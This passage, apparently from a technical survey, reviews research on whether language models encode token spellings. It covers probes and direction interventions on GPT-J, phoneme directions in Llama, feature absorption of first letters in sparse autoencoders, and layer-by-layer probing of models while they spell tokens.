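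Saldaña Ulloa also trained a linear probe to distinguish real words, invented words that follow spelling rules, and strings that break those rules. The probe was 93.3% accurate at its best layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It could succeed even if the model had only learned which tokens usually occur together and did not represent individual letters. The study is therefore evidence that sensitivity to word forms grows with training, but it does not show when letters become readable.

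In behavioural tests, the Pythia models that Ciaccio and colleagues studied began to recognise parts of words within the first billion tokens of training, but *The Strawberry Problem* reports that the ability to solve 19 synthetic character tasks emerges suddenly and late in training. The two studies used different tasks and models, but letter information might well become partly readable long before a model can use it reliably.

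### Spelling or its correlates?

In these experiments, nanoGPT could have learned everything the probes found without representing letters as such. It only had to learn which tokens follow each other and which words are used in similar ways. A probe trained on thousands of spellings can then learn that one pattern of use tends to go with *b* and another with *y*.

An embedding still carries information about letters if enough weak clues together make *y* predictable, wherever those clues came from. But their origin affects how useful the probe's direction is to later layers. For example, a direction that mostly represents "adverb" would be of little use for spelling "system".

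Testing probes on words whose part of speech is a misleading clue could help distinguish probes that detect spelling from those that rely on grammar. A probe that detects spelling should classify "often" and "soon" as lacking a *y* even though they are adverbs, and "system" as containing one even though it is a noun. A probe that relies on grammar would do much worse on these words than on "quickly". Neither Kaushal and Mahowald nor Sato and Sasano report such a test.

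These clues seem insufficient to explain GPT-J's results. Its probes were far more accurate than nanoGPT's, and their pattern of success does not match any single clue. Grammar should help most with letters other than those the probes detected best. Token boundaries should help most with letters at the edges of a token, but recall depended little on a letter's position. Many clues together might produce such an even pattern, or GPT-J may have learned spellings more directly.

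The most obvious possible source of letter information is explicit spelling in the training text, such as word lists, spelling lessons and words written out letter by letter. Sato and Sasano acknowledge that they did not control for explicit spelling, and that larger models may rely on different clues than nanoGPT does. Retraining a large model without this text and then probing it would test the explanation directly, but would be expensive.

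## Letter directions in GPT-J's embeddings, and what happens when they are removed

The success of Kaushal and Mahowald's MLP probes doesn't show whether GPT-J's embeddings encode each letter as a single direction or in a more complicated way, because MLP probes can detect both. In the LessWrong post *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, Watkins and Bloom (2023) tried linear probes, which use one direction per letter, and found that they did almost as well. They then subtracted these directions from embeddings, or added them, to test whether GPT-J uses them when it names a letter.

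### Linear probes, tested on their own training tokens

On the letter-presence task, Watkins and Bloom say their linear probes, with almost no tuning, achieved F1 scores surprisingly close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's MLP probes. The comparison favors the linear probes, because Kaushal and Mahowald scored theirs on held-out tokens, whereas Watkins and Bloom used all 46,893 GPT-J tokens that consist of English letters, including those the probes had trained on. A footnote in the post mentions concerns about overfitting and notes that the linear probes beat the MLP probes on *j*, *x*, *q* and *z*, which should not normally happen, since an MLP probe can learn anything a linear probe can.

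Those are the four rarest letters, and rare letters are the easiest to memorise. Only 78 of the tokens begin with *x*, for example. Suppose that all embeddings were random vectors of length 1 with 4,096 entries, and that a probe's direction were simply the sum of the 78 vectors for *x*. Its dot product with each of those 78 would be about 1, and with any other token about 0, give or take

$$\sqrt{78/4096} \approx 0.14$$

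A threshold of about 0.63 would then separate the two groups almost perfectly, although the vectors contain no information about spelling. This would fail for *s*, which begins 4,266 tokens, because the random variation would be as large as the signal. Memorising therefore explains high scores more easily for rare letters than for common ones, so high scores for rare letters are weak evidence that the embeddings encode spelling.

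### Naming the first letter

To test whether GPT-J uses the directions, Watkins and Bloom needed a question the model could answer with a single token. Asking whether a word contains a given letter did not work, because GPT-J tended to answer yes to everything, even for words it could spell. They asked about the first letter instead and trained 26 new linear probes, one for each possible first letter.

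These probes can name a letter together. The cosine similarity between a token's embedding $h$ and a letter's direction $w$ is

$$\cos(h, w) = \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Watkins and Bloom computed it for all 26 directions and chose the letter with the highest value. This gave the right first letter for 98.7% of tokens. GPT-J itself, given two worked examples and asked to complete a sentence of the form *The string "peace" begins with the letter*, was right for 96.7% of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens.

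The 98.7% again includes training tokens, so it doesn't measure how well the directions would work on new ones. Memorising is unlikely to explain most of it, because by a rough calculation, a least-squares fit to random embeddings would get only a little over a third of its own training tokens right. But memorising could easily account for the last few percentage points, so the probes' lead over the prompted model means little.

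Watkins and Bloom argue that generalisation is irrelevant because they want to know whether GPT-J learned to use these directions for its own, fixed vocabulary. That is reasonable for the interventions, which test use directly, but less so for their suggestion that the two similar accuracies already hint at a shared mechanism. The probes' accuracy is partly a product of their training. Watkins and Bloom also report that the probes and the prompted model mostly fail on different tokens. If GPT-J compared similarities in the same way as the probes, it should fail on roughly the same ones.

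### Why a similarity of zero can still win

The first intervention was the one used in amnesic probing, but with a single direction per token. For *peace*, Watkins and Bloom removed the part of the embedding that lies along the direction for *p*, put the result into the prompt in place of the original, and asked for the first letter. A general version subtracts that part $k$ times:

$$h_k = h - k\,\frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

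Setting $k = 1$ projects the embedding onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $w$, so the embedding's similarity with $w$ becomes zero. Setting $k = 2$ reflects the embedding across that hyperplane, which preserves its length and changes the sign of its similarity with $w$.

After the projection removed the letter direction, GPT-J still gave the right letter for about 94.5% of roughly 1,000 tokens. Its error rate rose by only about two percentage points, from about 3.3% on unaltered tokens.

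This need not mean that the direction is irrelevant. Every one of the 26 probes would now classify the token as not beginning with its letter, because each has a negative constant and so answers no when the dot product is zero. But a model that picks the highest of 26 similarities has no such threshold. Here are some made-up values for *peace*, on the assumption that the letter directions are at right angles to each other:

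| Direction | Original | Projected | Reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| *e* | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| *c* | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| *s* | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Highest | *p* | *p* | *e* |

After the projection, *p* still has the highest similarity, at zero, because all the others are negative. Another letter ranks above it only after the reflection. If the value for *e* had been 0.03 instead of −0.02, *e* would have ranked first after the projection.

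Real embeddings often resemble this example. For most tokens, only the right letter has a positive similarity, and the token's other letters tend to rank high among the remaining 25. When Watkins and Bloom projected the embeddings of all 46,893 tokens, the right letter still had the highest similarity for 74.4% of them.

### Reflection and stronger subtractions

The reflection had a much larger effect on GPT-J, though still a far smaller one than on the rule of picking the highest similarity:

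| Change to the embedding | $k$ | Highest similarity is wrong | GPT-J is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Projection | 1 | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| Reflection | 2 | 97.5% | 25.2% |
| Stronger subtraction | 5 | 99.5% | – |

After the reflection, GPT-J gave the wrong first letter for 265 of 1,052 sampled tokens. In 91% of these errors, it gave another letter from the same token, most often the second. A wrong letter chosen at random would appear in a six-letter token at most 20% of the time. So the reflection disrupted the information about which letter comes first but left much of the information about the other letters intact.

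Watkins and Bloom then raised $k$ in steps up to 29. GPT-J's answer changed from *n* to *e* at $k = 5$ for *neg*, from *a* to *d* at 11 for *administration*, and from *c* to *r* at 17 for *car*. For *contact*, the answer stayed *c* throughout. When the answer first changed, the new one was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, the third in 24.3% and the fourth in 10.7%, and later letters were rarer still. Part of this decline must come from token length, since a three-letter token has no fourth letter. Only 13.7% of the new answers were letters that the token does not contain.

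On average, the value of $k$ at which GPT-J failed was about four times larger than the value at which the similarity rule failed. Watkins and Bloom conclude that the model uses similarities with these directions but must also have other mechanisms.

### What large subtractions do to meaning

A large enough change to an embedding will disrupt any answer, so the errors are informative only if the rest of the embedding stays intact. To check this, Watkins and Bloom asked GPT-J for a typical definition of each altered token. For *hatred*, the model stopped naming *h* as the first letter at $k = 2$, but its definition remained "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility", with small variations, up to $k = 10$. At $k = 20$ the definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred"), and at $k = 40$ it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

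In almost all cases, according to the post, GPT-J could still define a word after it stopped identifying the word's first letter, but the post gives examples rather than a count. The 189 words tested were also a favourable selection, since all were whole English words for which GPT-J had switched from the first letter to the second, the cleanest outcome of the intervention. The margin was sometimes narrow. For *Growing*, the first letter was lost at $k = 8$, and the definition began to degrade somewhere between $k = 10$ and $k = 20$.

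The geometry makes some damage inevitable. If the original similarity is $c$, the similarity after the subtraction is

$$\frac{(1-k)\,c}{\sqrt{1 - c^2 + (1-k)^2 c^2}}$$

When $c = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, the similarity is −0.37 and the embedding is only 7% longer than before. At $k = 29$, the similarity is −0.94 and the embedding is three times its original length, so it consists mostly of the reversed letter direction.

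The extra length matters because layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer processes it. If the vector is three times as long, rescaling shrinks everything in it unrelated to the letter to about a third of its usual size. The unscaled vector also remains in the residual stream, where it makes the contributions of later layers relatively small.

Commenting on *Mapping the semantic void* (Watkins, 2023), a follow-up post about GPT-J's definitions of artificial embeddings, Joseph Miller objected that layer normalisation might explain why the definitions were vague. Watkins replied that he had come to doubt this, since GPT-J gives the same definition, "a person who is a member of a group", when the prompt contains no word to define. That suggests the phrase is a default answer, but it doesn't show that the altered embeddings were still usable. Watkins and Bloom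 had found that such definitions appear when an embedding is moved far enough in any direction, including a random one.

### Adding a letter

Adding a direction is a more specific test than removing one. General damage might stop GPT-J from giving the right letter, but it would be unlikely to make the model give one particular wrong letter out of 25.

Watkins and Bloom added the directions for three random letters, one at a time, to the embedding of each of 100 tokens. GPT-J gave the added letter as the token's first letter in about 94% of the 300 trials. In every failure it gave the original first letter, and all but two failures involved *q*, *x*, *y* or *z*, whose probes have the smallest weights. Scaling the directions to equal length raised the success rate to 98%. When they added the direction for *d* to *bit*, for example, GPT-J gave *d* as the first letter but still defined the word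 as a unit of information.

The size of the addition was critical:

| Length of the added vector | Added letter named as first | Effect on definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost never | little |
| 0.61 | usually | some damage |
| 1.21 | almost always | widespread damage |

GPT-J's embeddings have a length of about 2 and lie at a distance of about 1 from their average, so 0.61 is a large change. If an embedding had no similarity to the new letter's direction before, the change raises it to about 0.3. Watkins and Bloom say that ordinary embeddings point only very slightly towards their own first letter's direction. The experiment may therefore require a much stronger signal than any real token provides, perhaps because the signal has to outweigh other information about the original letter.

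### What the interventions establish about use

The post claims that GPT-J uses the linear information to carry out character-level tasks. The experiments that add letter directions support a weaker claim, that the model does not ignore the directions a probe can read, because later layers respond to them in a letter-specific way. The many errors that name the second or third letter also support this weaker claim.

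It is less clear how much GPT-J relies on letter directions for an ordinary token. Projection, the intervention that removes the direction without adding anything in its place, barely affected the answers. There are at least three possible reasons. First, the model may compare similarities across letters, as in the table for *peace*, so a similarity of zero to the correct letter's direction is often still enough. Second, the embedding may also encode the first letter along other directions. Unlike Elazar and colleagues, Watkins and Bloom removed just one direction and did not train a new probe on what was left. Third, GPT-J could recognise the token from the rest of its embedding and retrieve the spelling from the weights of its layers.

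The similarity rule cannot be the whole explanation. After the reflection, the rule fails for nearly every token, while GPT-J fails for a quarter of them. Of these errors, 44% of the rule's are letters that do not occur in the token, compared with 9% of GPT-J's.

The post also lacks a control that would show how much of the damage is specific to letters. Watkins and Bloom tried random directions when they studied definitions but report no such test for first letters. Projecting out a random direction would change almost nothing, so a better control would move each embedding as far as the letter intervention does, but in a random direction or along the direction for an unrelated property. This control matters most at high $k$, where the changes are largest.

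A probe can also memorise some of its training tokens, as in the example with *x*, so that its direction is built partly from their embeddings. Subtracting that direction many times from one of those embeddings also removes some of what identifies the token, which could impair the retrieval of any letter. GPT-J could still define the words at moderate values of $k$, which suggests that this effect is small there, at least for the words in that test. All these experiments used GPT-J, and linear letter probes have since failed on other models.

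### Spelling or sound?

A direction for *b* might represent the letter or the sound, since English words that begin with one nearly always begin with the other. Watkins and Bloom suspected that GPT models also have directions for sounds, because GPT-3's spelling mistakes are often phonetically plausible.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, 2025) found such directions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes, or speech sounds, occur in a word, using only the word's embedding. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when trained on random embeddings. A probe could learn almost nothing from random embeddings that applies to new words, so the 42% suggests either that the test included training words or that the scoring was lenient.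 The gap between the two figures still shows that the real embeddings contain information related to sound.

They also intervened. The prompt asked for words that rhyme with a given word, and they replaced the direction for its vowel with the direction for another:

$$h' = h + c\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})$$

As McLaughlin and colleagues increased $c$ for the word *leet*, the model's rhymes changed from words with the vowel of "see" to words with the vowel of "bed". Sometimes a third vowel appeared. For example, when they moved *store* slightly towards the vowel of "bed", the model produced words with the vowel of "see". They give examples of these changes but no overall success rate.

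Since English spelling and sound are closely related, the phoneme probe could be relying partly on letters. Better evidence that the model represents sound comes from an attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part. McLaughlin and colleagues swapped the outputs of individual components between prompts with different target words, and one head in layer 12 affected the choice of rhyme far more than any other. It copies information from the target word to the output position. When they translated its output into tokens, they found that it favoured similar sounds even in other scripts, such as an Arabic *sh* for "plush" and a Hindi *een* for "clean". These tokens share no Latin letters with the English words, though transliterated names in the training text could have linked the spellings.

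When they switched off this head together with two similar ones, the model began to build its answers from pieces, for example *l* followed by *ush* as a rhyme for "plush". Only some of these answers rhymed. The model may have fallen back on copying the written ending, which would mean it can use spelling as well as sound to look for rhymes.

Directions for sound also appear in later layers of other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features, on layer 20 of Gemma2 9B. One feature tends to be active on words that rhyme with "night" and another on words that rhyme with "deep". The difference between the two can steer the model from one rhyme to the other.

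Watkins and Bloom's lists are evidence that GPT-J's first-letter directions don't represent sound. The letter *c* often has the same sound as *k*, as in "cat" and "kit". If the direction for *c* represented that sound, some of the tokens most similar to it should begin with *k*, but the 1,243 most similar tokens all begin with *c*. Memorising could have helped to keep the *k* tokens out, but it is less effective for a letter that begins 4,000 tokens. A more direct test would use held-out words whose first letter is misleading, such as "phone", "knee" and "honest". If the directions represent spelling, "phone" should be closer to the direction for *p* than to the one for *f*.

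### Building letters into the hidden state

Researchers can train a model to keep letters in a known place instead of searching for them in a trained model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this with T5-small in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*. T5-small's hidden states have 512 entries, and the researchers reserved half of them for letters, divided into 16 slots of 16 entries each. A token's first letter belongs in the first slot, its second in the second, and so on. The other 256 entries are free for other information.

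The training method makes the model use the slots. Suppose the task is to reverse a string. The model receives *abc*, for which the right answer is *cba*, and separately *def*. The researchers copy the contents of the first slot for *def*, which should hold *d*, into the third slot for *abc*. If the slots work as intended, the model now has *abd* and should answer *dba*. Any other answer counts as an error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training also continues on ordinary examples of the task, without swaps.

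Because the swaps move letters between different positions, the model has to represent *d* the same way in every slot. Huang and colleagues use this to handle tokens absent from the training data. They average the slot contents for each letter over the training tokens to get one standard vector per letter. To reverse the unfamiliar token *stressed*, they feed in familiar tokens of the same total length and overwrite their slots with the standard vectors for *s*, *t*, *r* and so on.

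They compared the method with token-based and character-based models on six tasks. Character-based models remained the best at purely formal tasks such as reversal. The method did best on the two tasks that combine spelling with meaning and context, which were correcting a misspelled word in a sentence and finding a hidden word that fits a definition. It was also much more robust to unfamiliar token sequences than standard token-based training.

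Whether GPT-J uses the letter information in its embeddings has to be inferred from how it responds to changes along directions found by a probe. By contrast, training with separate letter slots penalises a model whenever changing a slot fails to change the answer correctly, so the model is trained to use the slots. But this shows only that a transformer can store letters in separate, interchangeable parts of its hidden state. Ordinary training on text has no such penalty and does not push a model to keep letters in separate slots, or even to encode them all in the embedding before the first layer.

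## First-letter information in the middle layers and in sparse autoencoders

A model's layers can add letter information that the embedding lacks, so researchers also look for letters in hidden states. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for finding first letters in the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Linear probes learn from labelled examples, while SAEs split hidden states into features without labels. The probes identified first letters more reliably, largely because the SAEs spread first-letter information across several features, while a probe can read it along one direction.

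### First-letter probes in Gemma-2-2B

The prompt consists of worked examples, such as *tartan has the first letter: T*, and an unfinished line of the same form for another word, such as *dog*, which the model should complete with *D*. Every word in the task is a single token. Chanin and colleagues used logistic regression to train a linear probe for each letter on the hidden state at the word's position, here that of *dog*. They trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest.

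They don't mention keeping variants such as "short" and "SHORT" on the same side of this split, so the probes' scores may be somewhat too high. The worked examples also come before *dog*, so the task may have prompted some of the letter information in the hidden state. Acharya and colleagues avoid this by using a neutral sentence.

Given ten examples, Gemma-2-2B accurately named the first letter of tokens of all lengths, but its accuracy at spelling whole tokens fell as the tokens got longer.

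Chanin and colleagues estimated how much the hidden state at each position and layer affects the output, to find where the model holds the letter when it answers. In a sample prompt about the word *dog*, the effect moved from the word position to the output position at around layer 18 of 26. By then, attention has copied the letter to the output position, and changing the hidden state at *dog* has little effect on the answer. A probe might still read the letter at *dog* in layer 20, but the answer would no longer depend on it being there.

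### Finding letters without labels

An SAE is a small network that compresses nothing. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, which adds its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activation, so only a few latents are active for any one token. The average number of active latents per token is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "starts with S".

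Chanin and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. These SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per layer. For each letter, the researchers chose the latent whose encoder weights had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out clearly. Using labelled examples to choose the single latent that best predicts the letter gave nearly the same results, so the choice does not depend much on the probe. Both methods needed labels to find the letter latents, although training the SAEs did not require any.

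No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores, which the paper plots by layer without listing the values. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents had high precision and low recall, so a latent for *s* was rarely active on the wrong tokens but missed many that begin with *s*. The reverse was true in SAEs with a high L0. The latent for *z* did best at the lowest L0, while those for other letters did best at around 30 to 50.

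Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the probes were trained on first-letter labels for thousands of tokens and the SAEs were not. A few latents also covered only part of a letter's tokens but followed a clear pattern. In one layer 0 SAE, for example, one latent responded to tokens starting with lowercase *l* and another to tokens starting with capital *L*. This feature splitting does little harm, because a researcher can easily recognise both latents and combine them. But many of the missed tokens followed no such pattern.

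### Why the latent for *s* misses "short"

In an SAE on layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with *s*, with an F1 of 0.81. It activates on most such tokens but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it.

Another latent, 1085, is active on "short" and its variants, such as "SHORT". From its most active examples, a researcher would conclude that it represents this one word. But its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for *s*. That is only about a fifth of the similarity of latent 6510, but latent 1085 is about five times as active:

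| | Latent 6510 on a typical *s* word | Latent 1085 on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the probe | about 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Relative activation | 1 | about 5 |
| Contribution along the probe's direction | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

The reconstruction of "short" contains about as much of the *s* direction as that of any other *s* word, but that direction comes from the latent for the word instead of the latent for the letter. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

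The probe is unaffected because it reads the whole vector. If $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $e$ is the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the probe's weighted sum is

$$w^\top h = \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + w^\top e$$

Only the total matters to the probe. It makes no difference whether one latent contributes the *s* component or another does.

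Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They set the activation of one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other 25. They added back the part of the hidden state that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the SAE itself would not change the output. For "short", removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They report that in a typical case of absorption, the effect of the absorbing latent is above 6, while that of every other latent is well below 0.5. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a drop of 6 makes the correct letter about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong one.

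This could have happened because the model has to recognise the word "short" before it can spell it. To check, they repeated the test after subtracting the probe's direction from the latent's direction. Removing what was left no longer had a significant effect.

The second test is especially convincing because they subtracted so little. The cosine similarity was 0.12, so the probe's direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the squared length of the latent's direction. The other 98.6%, which presumably represents the word's meaning and use, hardly affected the answer. By contrast, when Watkins and Bloom removed a first-letter direction from the embedding in GPT-J, the model still usually answered correctly. The results are compatible, since a correct letter can lose much of its lead and still have the highest score, and they also come from different models and layers.

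In another intervention, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this shifted the answer substantially on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption may also explain this unevenness. If another latent had absorbed a word's first letter, switching off the main latent would not remove the information about that letter.

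### Why sparsity leads to absorption

Absorption follows from how SAEs are trained. Every time "short" occurs, "starts with *s*" is also true, so using two latents is redundant. Chanin and colleagues proved that merging them lowers the training loss in a simplified case. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with *s*" and $v$ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The hidden state is $u$ for most *s* words and $u + v$ for "short". A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

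| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for *s* | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
| Latent for "short" | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

For "short", the first latent has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the second an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. But the total activation is $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the latent for *s* is inactive on "short". For other *s* words nothing changes.

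Real features vary in strength, so absorption can be incomplete. When Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data in which the strength of the general feature varied, its latent often stayed weakly active alongside the specific one. They call this partial absorption. It also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents instead of penalising total activation, and in SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

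A result from June 2026 helps to show that the training objective is at fault, rather than the arrangement of the hidden states. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when a latent can be active on exactly that set. For SAEs that use ReLU, a single latent can do this if and only if a flat boundary separates the examples from everything else. (More precisely, the smallest convex region around the examples must not touch the closed convex region around the rest.)

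A linear probe also draws a flat boundary, so wherever a probe separates the *s* words perfectly, a latent with the same weights could do the same. Zhang and colleagues stress that their theorems describe what an SAE can represent, not what training will find. In the simplified case above, training tilts the latent's boundary until "short" falls on the wrong side.

### Measuring absorption

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked at tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter are inactive. They counted a case as absorption if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the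 letter.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. A wider SAE has more latents available for individual words, and a sparser one gains more from switching off a redundant latent. The rate showed no obvious trend across layers 0 to 17. The measure doesn't work in later layers, because attention has already moved the letter information from the word position, so removing a latent there has little effect. Chanin and colleagues consider the rate an underestimate, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter.

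Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, revised the measure to cover these cases and to work at every layer. They dropped the test of whether a latent affects the answer and looked only at how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction $p$, scaled to length 1. For a token that the probe classifies correctly, the score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} f_i\, (d_i^\top p)}{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} f_i\, (d_i^\top p) + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, (d_i^\top p)}$$

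where the "others" are latents with a positive contribution that are not among the letter's main latents. If the main latents already account for the hidden state's whole component along $p$, the score is zero. Suppose that the main latent for *s* contributes 4 units and other latents contribute 6. The new score is 0.6, while the original measure would not count this token because the main latent is active.

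Karvonen and colleagues chose settings that count any positive contribution, however small. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 or −0.02. Dozens of unrelated latents could therefore add up to a noticeable score by chance. This is unlikely to explain the main trend, because chance contributions should grow with the number of active latents (L0), whereas Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0.

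They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, absorption increased with width for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which had the least absorption overall. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the hidden state several times, using nested subsets of its latents. The smallest subset has too few latents to give each word its own, so it tends to learn general ones such as "starts with *s*". Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the hidden state slightly less accurately as a result.

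Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed an SAE that switches latents on and off in groups of six directions. The sparsity limit applies to whole groups, so using a second direction within an active group does not count against it. On layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, mean first-letter absorption was 11.3%, compared with 25.3% for BatchTopK, a standard design of the same size. The share of cases in which the main latents were practically inactive fell from 21.4% to 8.7%. However, the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the model's ability to predict text (98.7% against 99.7%).

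Dalili and Mahdavi argue that SAEs fragment features because many features need several dimensions, as when a model arranges the months of the year in a circle. The evidence for this is weak for first letters. When they shrank the groups from six directions to two, absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4% for families of concepts such as weekdays and colours, but only from 11.3% to 13.9% for first letters. So a first letter may need only one or two dimensions, and the improvement may come mostly from the relaxed sparsity limit.

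### Is the probe's direction the right standard?

The labels in these experiments are certain, since "short" starts with *s* whatever a probe predicts. The measures also rely on the probe's direction. Karvonen and colleagues treat this direction as the "ground truth" for how the model represents the letter, and count everything along it as letter information.

The probe's direction may encode more than the letter. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe can put weight on unrelated properties that help it classify correctly. It can also memorise words in its training data. If these include "Short" and "SHORT", the probe can classify them by giving some weight to the direction that represents the word itself. Latent 1085 would then have a positive cosine similarity with the probe even if the latent carried no letter information, and the revised measure would indicate absorption.

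The original experiment rules out this explanation for "short". If the overlap consisted only of the word's own direction, the remaining 98.6% of the latent should have affected the answer in much the same way. Instead, removing the probe's direction from the latent eliminated the effect. The model must therefore use something along that direction, although the direction need not match exactly what the model uses. *SAEBench* drops the intervention, which lets it cover later layers but removes this check.

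The assumption is also less reliable in small models. Absorption scores on Pythia-160M followed substantially different patterns from those on Gemma, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent spelling less robustly. If so, a probe's direction is a poor standard for judging an SAE, because the model may have no clear letter direction to recover.

The fragmented picture from the SAE may also be partly right. The early layers may look up each word's first letter separately, so that "starts with *s*" is initially one of many facts about "short". Later layers could still read these first-letter facts along one shared direction, which would explain why the probe works and why its direction affects the answer. A probe cannot reveal word-by-word storage because it measures only the combined effect of these facts.

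Both absorption measures work in layers 0 to 17, so comparing them token by token there would show how far the probe's direction can be trusted without an intervention. If many latents contribute along that direction but don't affect the model's answer, the revised measure is counting something other than the letter. Excluding all variants of the test words from the probe's training data would remove the most obvious source of such errors.

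## Probing every layer while a model spells a token

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui trained probes on every layer of four models as the models spelled tokens, predicting one letter at a time. The probes could reliably read letters after the first only at a certain depth, which the paper calls the breakthrough. Hiraoka and Inui concluded that embeddings contain only part of the spelling and that later layers reconstruct the rest. However, their layer probes read the output position, so the breakthrough may only mark the depth at which letters reach that position, not where the model stores them.

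### Spelling single tokens

The models were LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B. In preliminary trials, models of about 3 billion parameters had spelled too poorly to be useful. For each model, Hiraoka and Inui took every token in the vocabulary that begins a word, has at least five letters and contains only lowercase letters, including fragments such as *immedi*. This gave 19,724 tokens for LLaMA3, 47,833 for Gemma, 18,973 for Qwen and 6,130 for Amber. They left out words that are split into several tokens, because when *tokens* is split into *token* + *s*, for example, the second token reveals the last letter.

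The prompt contained three worked examples, such as *hello : h e l l o*, followed by a new token and a colon. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without error, but Amber spelled only 58.9%. All four models got the first letter right in over 94% of cases and the fifth in over 70%. Their accuracy hardly depended on token length, whereas Gemma-2-2B, the smaller model that Chanin and colleagues studied, spelled long tokens less accurately.

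Extra letters also count as errors. A model that completed *immedi* to "immediate" would fail even though its first five letters were right. This may explain part of the difference between Amber's scores for single letters and for whole tokens.

### Naming the N-th letter from the embedding

To find out how much of a token's spelling is in its embedding, Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate MLP probe for each of the first five letters. Each probe chose among 26 letters. They trained the probes on 90% of the tokens and tested them on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times with different test tokens.

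For LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen, the probes predicted the first letter correctly over 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell steadily for later letters, and the gap between it and the models' own spelling accuracy widened. Amber's probes did much worse, even on the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui concluded that embeddings do not encode a token's full spelling, and that the model stores letters beyond the first mainly in its upper layers.

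The random split may have inflated the probe scores, because it did not keep related forms such as "dreams" and "dreaming" in the same set. Using only lowercase tokens with a leading space did exclude variants such as "Dreams". The length of training may have lowered the scores. Hiraoka and Inui trained each probe for a fixed 300 passes through the data, by which point the training loss had levelled off. A large probe can memorise many training tokens in that time, and stopping earlier might have improved its accuracy on new ones.

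Amber's low scores could also result from a lack of data, since its probes had about 5,500 training tokens and the other models' probes had at least 17,000. Hiraoka and Inui consider this unlikely, because probes on Amber's middle layers did reasonably well with the same number of tokens. But those probes read the output position, where the model is about to output the letter being probed. That pattern is probably easier to learn and so takes fewer examples.

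### Knowing the letters but not their order

The low scores for later letters are compatible with the success of letter-presence probes, because an N-th-letter probe has to identify where an *e* is in a token, not just detect that the token contains one. Kaushal and Mahowald's letter-presence probes detected second letters almost as reliably as first ones on GPT-J's embeddings.

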